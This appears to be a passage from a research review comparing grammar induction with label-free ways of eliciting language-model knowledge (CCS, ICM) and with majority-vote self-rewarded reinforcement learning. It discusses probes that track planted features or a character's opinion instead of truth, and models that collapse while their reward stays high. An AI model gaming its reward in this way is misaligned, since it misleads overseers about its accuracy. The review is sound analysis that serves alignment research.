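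If nobody can grade the answers, general constraints are the kind of human knowledge most likely to remain available. People can know that a statement and its negation are not both true without knowing which is true, just as they can know that speakers have limited memory without being able to parse every sentence. But a constraint that sounds sensible may still fail. Smith and Eisner had a plausible argument for deleting words, and without the gold tags they would have had little reason to give it up.

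People can tune choices only on tasks they can grade, so tuned choices for other tasks would have to carry over from those. Jin and colleagues tried something like this when they used their English settings unchanged on other languages. On Chinese, their parser got an F1 of 38.9, slightly better than CCL at 37.1 and UPPARSE at 38.2. On German, it got 40.8, well below UPPARSE at 47.7. Part of the shortfall comes from the parser's two-way splits, which limited its German score to 67.5. Choosing a truth probe by its accuracy on labelled questions raises the same doubt about whether the choice will carry over to questions people can't grade.

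Human knowledge that amounts to labels, such as part-of-speech tags, is the hardest kind to replace, but people may still be able to provide some of it. Tagging a word is much easier than drawing a sentence's parse tree, so a person who cannot do the main task may still be able to label part of it. Adding a few checked answers to reinforcement learning would be a more explicit form of labelling.

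### Gains that needed little linguistics

Not every improvement came from telling the learner about language. When Smith and Eisner increased the text from 12,000 to 96,000 words, EM's accuracy on ambiguous words rose from 49.5% to 60.9%, with the same dictionary rules and the same model. The best result in their main comparison came from the same-length neighbourhood, which contains no idea of what makes a sentence ungrammatical. It beat EM by 18 points. They don't fully explain this difference, since that objective is close to what EM would optimise with the same kind of model, but linguistic advice about bad sentences cannot be the reason. (Both methods did depend on the tag dictionary.)

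Jin and colleagues found that most of their grammars beat a parser that always branches to the right, which got an F1 of 48 on their development sentences, even though many of the runs had no depth limit and learned from words instead of tags. The neural PCFGs that Chen and colleagues trained on likelihood alone also beat right-branching trees comfortably, mainly because they parametrised the rules better. The vocabulary result is a reason for a little caution about that example.

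Retraining a parser on its own output needs no additional gold trees either. Shi and colleagues tuned each of the four neural parsers on 15 trees, then retrained it this way for five rounds. The retraining raised F1 by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

*An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods* (2020) compared recent parsers with ones from a decade earlier on English and Japanese, using standardised data and scoring, and found no clear advantage for the recent ones. Some of the apparent progress between papers may therefore have come from differences in experimental settings.

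### Whether the claim could be false

Every learner has to prefer some grammars to others that fit the sentences equally well, and a person designed the learner. If any such preference counts as human knowledge, then the claim that improvements to grammar induction work by reintroducing human knowledge is true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

We can make the claim testable with a narrower definition, under which a preference contains knowledge of the target if a designer who wanted different trees would have chosen a different preference. Klein and Manning's learner systematically made determiners the heads of noun phrases, as many linguists do. When Klein and Manning changed the gold trees to match, the score rose from 43.2% to 55.7% with no change to the learner. A designer who wanted determiners as heads would have to rewrite any universal rule that makes nouns govern determiners,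 but could keep the sparse prior and the memory limit. By this definition, the universal rules and the right-leaning decoder contain a lot of knowledge of the target, while a sparse prior contains very little.

Another way to measure how much a method relies on gold scores is to compare how well it does with the setting its own objective would select and with the setting gold labels would select. In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, the difference is zero for the compound PCFG, about 1 point for DIORA and about 13 for ON-LSTM. Smith and Eisner made the same comparison for their taggers. With 96,000 words, using gold tags to choose the smoothing would have added 1.2 points for EM and 4.3 for swaps. With the smallest dictionary and added spelling features, swaps would have gained 11 points, from 78.4% to 89.5%. So the claim is false as a universal rule. Some repairs work without gold scores,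 but several of the largest gains needed either labels or advice specific to the target.

Both tests miss one way that gold scores can matter. Researchers have compared grammar-induction methods on the same treebank for decades, and a constraint that lowers the score is less likely to be published or reused. Even a constraint that nobody tuned may therefore be well known only because it did well against gold trees. A designer could write the same kinds of constraints for a task without an answer key, but would not have decades of results showing which ones to keep.

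## Tests of consistency objectives for eliciting what a model knows

In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free objective based on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS looks inside a pretrained language model for a signal that behaves as truth should. They hoped to recover what the model knows, meaning the information about the world encoded in its weights, even when its output is wrong.

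### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts with yes-no questions without their answers. It turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and CCS records its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network computes at the end of each text.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No"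 text, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by always outputting 0.5, so the right-hand term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. The final answer depends on whether the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half, but the loss doesn't determine which side means "yes".

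Burns and colleagues tried CCS on ten datasets, including the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles and questions of common sense. These are the averages for five models:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, adjusted so that half its answers fall each way | 67.2% |
| Direction of greatest variation in the activations | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on the true labels | 83.7% |

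CCS also varied about half as much as direct questioning when the wording of the prompt changed. Burns and colleagues then tested prompts that began with a series of absurdly wrong answers. One model's accuracy under direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its accuracy under CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have recovered knowledge that the output had lost, although correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models, so the wrong answers may have lowered accuracy because they made the prompt unusual rather than because they were false.

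The second row of the table, which became important later, shows results for principal component analysis (PCA) applied to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair. PCA finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It did nearly as well as CCS, even though it has no consistency term. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is salient in language models, meaning prominent enough for an unsupervised method to find easily. Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to train a good probe. PCA's result could also mean that the consistency objective contributed little to CCS's performance.

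### Many features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that features with no connection to truth can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly. The questions can be divided in any way between a "Yes" group and a "No" group. If the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text of every question in the first group, and the reverse in the second, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. Ten questions can be divided in 1,024 ways, and only one of these gives the right answer to all ten.

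They also prove a version for probes that are less than perfect. Take any probe and replace p with 1 − p in both halves of whichever pairs you choose. The loss stays the same, so every probe has a counterpart that gives any other set of answers and scores equally well. (This theorem uses a slightly corrected loss, because the original treats outputs near 0 and near 1 differently.)

This is a more extreme form of the identifiability problem from grammar induction. Likelihood rules out most grammars, but the CCS loss on its own does not rule out any set of answers. The probe's form does restrict the choice, because a weighted sum of activations can only give answers that match some direction in them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfect probe exists for every set of answers, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training will find it.

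The proofs leave open what breaks the tie, so Farquhar and colleagues turned to experiments.

### Random words and other people's opinions

In one experiment, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to prompts about film reviews. Both halves of a contrast pair got the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both halves the same output and have a high loss. But a probe can satisfy the loss perfectly by combining the word with the answer, giving a high output only to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed".

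With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the altered prompts, the same as guessing. PCA and a clustering method had learned to separate the two random words instead, as had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Results varied more on other data. PCA and clustering still mostly identified an article's topic correctly, and a model trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words.

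In a second experiment, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. For the instruction-trained model, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar result.

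In the subtlest version, Alice never gave an opinion on the question being tested. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her identifying topics correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would have, and did relatively well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering were mostly unaffected, and the instruction-trained model's probes remained accurate.

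A probe trained on the true labels worked well in all of these experiments, which suggests that the activations contained the correct answer but the unsupervised methods did not find it. However, the labelled probe was evaluated on its own training data, so its results may be overstated. Plots of the activations also show both features, with the planted one more prominent.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the Alice result. First, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent her opinion. It could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. Second, they report all 50 random starts for each method, whereas Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, which might have avoided some of the bad probes. But the theorems give no reason to expect that it would,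 since a probe for Alice's opinion can have as low a loss as a probe for the truth.

Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, probes for Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. If a probe had found the model's knowledge, its accuracy shouldn't depend on that instruction. Someone without the answers would also have no principled way to choose a prompt.

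### What a person would believe

The random words are artificial, and a better objective could probably exclude them. A more serious problem is that the objective could find an accurate prediction of what a person would believe instead of the truth.

This worry comes from the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. A model may be able to work out both the true answer to a question and the answer a careful human expert would give. Both sets of answers satisfy the rule about negation, since the expert also believes either a statement or its opposite. The two sets are identical on questions that experts answer correctly, so testing a probe on those questions can't show which set it has found. They differ only on questions the expert gets wrong, which are the ones people wanted the probe for.

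Burns was more optimistic in a companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), which raises the possibility of recovering superhuman beliefs from a model's representations. One idea was that few features would behave like truth, so people could list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could have its own consistent feature.

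Stricter consistency rules might exclude some of the things a test could mistake for the model's own knowledge, such as its representation of what a person believes. Real people often contradict themselves across related questions, so an accurate representation of a person's beliefs should fail a sufficiently thorough test. The hardest case to exclude is probably a representation of a careful person with mistaken premises, who can be as consistent as anyone. Farquhar and colleagues speculate that future methods will remain vulnerable for this kind of reason, but their experiments cover only the methods that existed at the time.

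### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen and colleagues proposed a stronger objective in 2025, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). ICM searches for a complete set of "True" or "False" labels for a set of claims and then trains the model on those labels, whereas CCS trains a probe on activations.

The score of a labelled set D has two parts:

U(D) = α × Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

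The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim x_i, the method gives the pretrained model all the other claims with their labels and measures the probability the model assigns to the label y_i. The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. I(D) counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same maths problem as true. The number α sets the balance between the sum and I(D) and usually starts at 50.

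Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two say that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two say that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The sensible labels are false, true, false, true. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three labelled claims, the score is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. Labelling all four claims true is an even simpler pattern, so the probabilities might be 0.95, and predictability would then contribute about −10. Two pairs of claims contradict each other, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, so the penalty is 4 and the score is about −14. With these invented probabilities, the absurd labelling scores higher than the sensible one.

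Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs contradictions directly. Finding the best possible set of labels would take far too long, and the search proceeds one claim at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds more probable in view of the rest.
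3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, accept it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), then return to step 2.

The number T starts at 10 and gradually decreases, so the search becomes less likely to accept a worse score. A fall of 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some worse scores lets the search escape from poor early labels, which EM has no comparable way to do. The search needed two to four steps per claim on average.

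After training Llama models on the resulting labels, Wen and colleagues got these percentages of correct answers on new examples:

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
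| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels are the true answers in the first three rows and the judgements of individual crowd workers in the last. These results are so good that Wen and colleagues were suspicious of them at first. They reran the experiments after removing the labels from the files, and a co-author replicated the findings with separate code.

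The last row shows that ICM predicted the majority opinion of four people better than labels from one person at a time did. This is useful, but it doesn't show that ICM surpasses human judgement in general, because the majority opinion was itself the standard of accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and the researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which scored the assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model, the one used in production for Claude 4 Opus, evaluated both assistants, so the result depends on how accurate that model is, and people presumably had a part in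 training it.

### The limits of mutual predictability

ICM cannot find a concept that isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asking which of two poems was better without explaining the preference. ICM did no better than guessing. This is hardly a fault, since no one could guess such a rule from the question. A more worrying case is a clear question where the model finds another feature more salient than the one asked about.

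Removing the consistency rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On the task of comparing responses, however, the search without them almost always collapsed to giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success and that the rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

That makes the method more like grammar induction. On newspaper text, EM made the hidden structure more regular. Mutual predictability rewards regular labels directly, and giving everything the same label is the most regular choice. Unlike in grammar induction, a pretrained model determines what counts as regular. If truth is a pattern that the model recognises easily, correct labels will score well, but so might labels that follow Alice's opinion. Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses the problem Farquhar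 and colleagues raised, but Wen and colleagues' benchmarks support this only for data without a strong competing feature.

### Tests on less convenient data

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised elicitation on datasets that each lacked one convenient property of the usual benchmarks. They identify three such properties: no feature is more salient than truth, the training examples are evenly divided between true and false, and the model can answer every question.

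They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. ICM required too much compute, so they used a method that needs less and repeatedly labels examples using the model's own previous labels. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM. They also tested a probe trained on comparing the sizes of numbers, an easy task with known answers, hoping it would carry over to harder tasks.

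To test salience, the researchers had the model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer from a randomly chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and altering its verb tenses changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

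Some of that 10-point loss may be reasonable, since a professor is usually right about school mathematics. The professor's opinion was worthless in this dataset, but discovering that would require labels. A probe whose answers match the professor's opinion could still reflect the model's best guess, so the drop doesn't prove that the probe has missed what the model believes. The drop is still a problem for anyone who wants correct answers.

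Results on political statements are harder to explain away. Canavan and colleagues used statements from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning, as they should, but nearly every method's answers still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

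An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these political claims are accurate, which would lower any method's accuracy score. But ignorance alone would produce answers unrelated to either label, so it does not explain why the answers followed political leaning. In a real application, the method would appear to have worked because it would give confident and consistent answers to every question.

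### Unbalanced data and impossible questions

Canavan and colleagues expected CCS to work poorly on unbalanced training data. If every solution in the training set is wrong, then a text is false exactly when it calls the solution true. Subtracting the average for each ending should then remove the information about truth along with the information about the final word.

Surprisingly, CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on wrong maths solutions as when trained on a balanced set. As expected, they did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. Performance here means the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on new examples, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

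Results were mostly worse on a more practical task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. A developer looking for attacks would usually have thousands of safe examples and very few malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers got an AUROC above 0.75. That probe doesn't use the unbalanced data, and it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The data also contained a possible giveaway, since 58% of the safe sequences but none of the malicious ones included a command from a weaker model.

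To test how methods handle impossible questions, the researchers mixed maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of text in the same way, and it approaches 100% if the political claims all get nearly the same middling score. No method reached 60% without labels for the mixed data, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A method's high confidence therefore didn't mean that a question had a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods simply separated the two sources of text.

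None of the methods did well on all three challenges. This is strong evidence against relying on a single benchmark, but weaker evidence about label-free training as a whole. The study left out methods that fine-tune the model, which was how Wen and colleagues got their best-known results, and methods that train a strong model on a weaker one's labels.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of improving the probes. One was to combine up to 256 of them in an ensemble, since some might track the truth even if the most prominent did not. In the label-free version, the method adds each new probe's answers unchanged if they match the existing ensemble's more than half the time, and reverses them first if they match less often. This favours whatever the probes have in common, which could be a mistake.

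The other remedy was to add labelled examples from an easy task. These can be included in the training loss alongside CCS, or they can be used to weight the probes in an ensemble. In the ensemble, the weights rise steeply with performance on the easy task, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Unsupervised training on the hard data produces candidate probes, and the easy labels help to choose among them, much like breaking a tie between grammars in grammar induction.

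Both ideas helped in some cases. When the question was about accuracy, every method except ensembles of PCA probes tracked political leaning instead. But the remedies didn't work reliably across the three challenges, and one ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked maths solutions poorly when the data also contained political claims. Easy labels can also only exclude a rival feature if it gives wrong answers on easy questions, so they can't exclude a prediction of what an expert would believe, which gets those questions right.

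*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) had proposed another repair, which groups the contrast pairs into clusters by their activations and subtracts averages within each cluster. This should work well on the random words. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, the planted feature has the same value for every "positive" text, so the subtraction removes the feature. When Canavan and colleagues tried this method on maths problems that included a professor's opinion, accuracy hardly improved. A method that removes a salient feature also needs a way to distinguish that feature from the truth.

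### The labels that chose the probe

As in grammar induction, some of the reported accuracy depends on human knowledge that isn't in the objective. The CCS loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy on the test set. Canavan and colleagues did the same with AUROC. Because of the same ambiguity, a classifier's accuracy could be either 90% or 10% when only its agreement with others was known.

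Choosing the sign uses one bit of information, and how much it raises the score depends on the probe. A useless probe tested on 400 questions would score about 52% on average instead of 50%, but a probe that has learned a misleading feature and gets 30% right would score 70%. For a good probe, a few checked questions are enough to find the correct sign. If the probe is right 71% of the time, taking the majority over 21 questions gives the correct sign about 98% of the time. The checked questions have to resemble the hard ones, however, or the sign may not carry over.

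Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. The side where the probe puts this combined claim is therefore the false side. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, uses this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method relies on the model representing combined claims properly, and it would work equally well for a feature representing what Alice believes.

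Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS also varied significantly with the layer that supplied the activations. They reported the best layer for each task, which makes CCS look better than it would in practice. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems and kept it for the other experiments, much as Jin and colleagues used English settings on other languages.

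Even the balanced datasets contained human knowledge, since the researchers needed the true labels to make half the examples true. ICM needs less of this kind of help. Its labels are words such as "True" and "False" whose meaning the model has already learned, so nobody has to work out which of two groups of answers is the true one. Wen and colleagues also adjusted α according to the speed of the search, without using labelled data. People mainly supply the question and the consistency rule.

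### Selecting a concept instead of building one

The main objection to comparing these methods with grammar induction is that the methods may only have to select a concept the pretrained model already has. If so, the failures of a small PCFG trained on a few thousand sentences might reveal very little about eliciting truth from a model trained on much of the internet.

Several results support the objection. CCS sometimes needed only one contrast pair, which is far too little data to construct a concept of truth. ICM starts with eight random labels, and even starting with eight wrong ones reduced its final accuracy only moderately. Its labels also trained the models better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. These results would be hard to explain if the methods had to learn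 the concept from scratch.

The TruthfulQA result is also some evidence against the worry that ICM finds what people believe rather than what is true. The questions test popular misconceptions, so a method that found what a typical person believes would do badly on them, but ICM got 90.9% right. However, the people who wrote the answers knew the truth, and the model's training data included text about it. A harder test would use questions that even the best-informed people get wrong, but nobody can yet write the answers to those. Some of the benchmark may also have been in the training data, although Wen and colleagues give reasons to think contamination was not a large factor.

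The objection falls short because selection has its own identifiability problem. Choosing one feature from a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, but a consistency rule that all thousand features satisfy provides none of those bits. The choice then depends on which feature is most salient. In the experiments with Alice, labelled probes showed that the right answer was available, but unsupervised probes still found her opinion. The concept could be found because it was already in the model, but that did not make it score better on the objective than other features.

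So the evidence supports the objection where the intended concept is the most salient one, as it seems to be on several standard benchmarks. Where another feature is more salient, the grammar comparison is fairly apt, because neither objective distinguishes the intended structure from the alternatives. For questions beyond human ability, we don't know which situation applies, and the model may not represent the answer at all. Burns and colleagues note that CCS can work only if the model can evaluate a statement and does so when it processes the text.

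In one respect, these experiments are less demanding than the ones on grammars. EM changes the parameters that define the hidden structure, and from a gold start it made a good structure worse. CCS never changes the language model, and the basic version of ICM changes it only after choosing the labels, so neither can degrade the model's concept of truth while searching for it. Reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward can degrade it, because every update changes the model that produces the next round of votes.

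## Tests of reinforcement learning on a model's own agreement

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. For mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known correct one. In 2025 several groups instead rewarded answers that matched the model's own most common answer to the problem. Their models at first improved about as fast as models trained on true answers, but many later collapsed, meaning their accuracy fell sharply while the reward stayed high or kept rising.

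### Rewards without an answer key

For a majority-vote reward, the model writes N solutions to the same problem, y₁ to y_N, and each solution y earns

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most frequent answer among y₁, …, y_N, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The five ending in 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Training typically compares each reward with the group's average, here 5/8, so it makes the five more likely and the other three less likely. If the correct answer is 15, this update makes the model less likely to give it.

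Other rewards measure the model's confidence within a single solution. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let p_t be its probability distribution over the possible tokens at position t, p_t(y_t) the probability of the token it actually wrote, and T the length of the solution. These are the main formulas that He and colleagues collect:

| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
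|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t), where U gives every token the same probability | The distributions are far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), where H is entropy | The model is rarely undecided about the next token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t) | The tokens it wrote were probable on average |
| Probability | Π_t p_t(y_t) | The whole solution was probable |

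All of these rewards rely on the model being right more often when it is sure of itself.

### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues applied majority voting to unlabelled test questions in a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's majority answer over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 problems. The trained model's single answers were, on average, more accurate than the original model's majority answers. This is puzzling if voting only teaches a model to repeat its most common answers.

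Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on three collections of problems and tested it on recent competition questions. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the collections, it matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, it reached 75% of the final performance of training on true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then got worse.

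Some of these gains may have little to do with the votes, since Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. But the early results are strong enough that the later decline needs explaining.

Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model produced essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question. A model that answers 0 to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward on every problem. Training also stops changing the model, because when all the solutions in a group earn the same reward, none is above average and the update is zero.

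### Sharpening a single problem

He and colleagues give the clearest account of how the reward affects one problem. They start with the usual training objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here π is the model in training and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reward stays fixed, the best possible model has a simple form:

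π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, the update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities.

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and various other answers share the remaining 0.25. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is e², or about 7.39. The wrong answer's 0.40 becomes 2.96, the rest still add up to 0.60, and the total is 3.56. Dividing by this total gives the second row below, and the later rows repeat the calculation with the latest model as the reference:

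| Exact updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The model now gives the answer that began with a lead of five percentage points almost every time. The right answer's probability shrinks by the same factor as that of every other minority answer, because they all receive the same reward.

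He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the majority answer's probability to 1. They call this sharpening, because it exaggerates a preference the model already had. With exact updates, the remaining distance from 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each time, or about 0.14 in the example. Real training is slower because it takes only part of each step. They extend the analysis to the confidence-based rewards.

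The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is reasonable with a very large number of samples but less so with few. In the example, with eight samples and the other answers widely scattered, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time. He and colleagues checked the assumption by training separately on four problems, with 1,024 samples for each. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% in 50 updates. They also trained separately on 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model became surer of the answer it started with, right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct.

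The theorem treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain collapse. If sharpening were all that happened, a model whose majority answer was right on 70% of problems would settle at 70% accuracy. Models trained with TTRL ended up more accurate than their original majority answers, and collapsing models end up much less accurate. In both cases, training on some problems must be changing the answers to others.

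### How the rewards fail

To see how common the decline is, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on DAPO with five label-free rewards. Early on, majority voting matched or slightly beat training on true answers, but its accuracy later fell. The other rewards failed in ways that match their formulas. The probability reward led to very short solutions, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a 50-token solution has a probability of about 0.005 and a 100-token solution about 0.00003. The two entropy rewards take averages, so padding a solution with predictable text raises them, and the model began to repeat itself. Self-certainty and majority voting got worse more slowly.

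The training settings affected how soon collapse occurred. With 32 samples per problem, majority-vote training collapsed within 180 updates, compared with 220 for 16 samples, while training with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards the most common answer. Training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes, with the most stable combination of settings.

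A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. This is a weak test of the penalty, though, because its weight was 0.005. By the formula above, the exact solution at that weight would multiply the majority answer's probability by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty provided practically no restraint.

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which goes a little beyond their evidence, because some of their runs never collapsed while they were watching. Self-certainty also stayed stable across different numbers of samples, though it improved the model very little. However, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

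Rahman and colleagues also tested majority voting on science questions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 updates as its answers converged on a single output. Only models with extra training in mathematics improved reliably.

### The model before training

The models that stayed stable longest had usually been well trained beforehand. In He and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, and its rewards matched the true ones more than 80% of the time throughout training. For a plain pretrained model of the same size, the match rate fell nearly to zero by update 200. A plain 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed by update 40, and fine-tuning it first on example answers only delayed the failure. Larger size did not help in the pairs they compared. A Qwen model with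 1.7 billion parameters, for example, stayed stable much longer than one with 4 billion. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards more readily.

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of preparation more directly by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning or with only the final solutions. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains only for the model that had seen full reasoning. Further pretraining on mathematical text made those gains larger. But the researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the success of the majority-vote training, which itself used no labels, depended on labels from the earlier stage.

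He and colleagues propose using the time until collapse as a test of a model that takes little compute. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from training on true answers. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. A developer without an answer key would need another sign of collapse. It would be easy to notice a model giving the same answer to every question, but by then the model would be ruined.

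### Small sets of problems

Training on fewer problems made collapse less likely. He and colleagues trained a model on random subsets of DAPO for 600 updates each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same pattern. The model trained on 32 problems also moved only about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512. The researchers suspect that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

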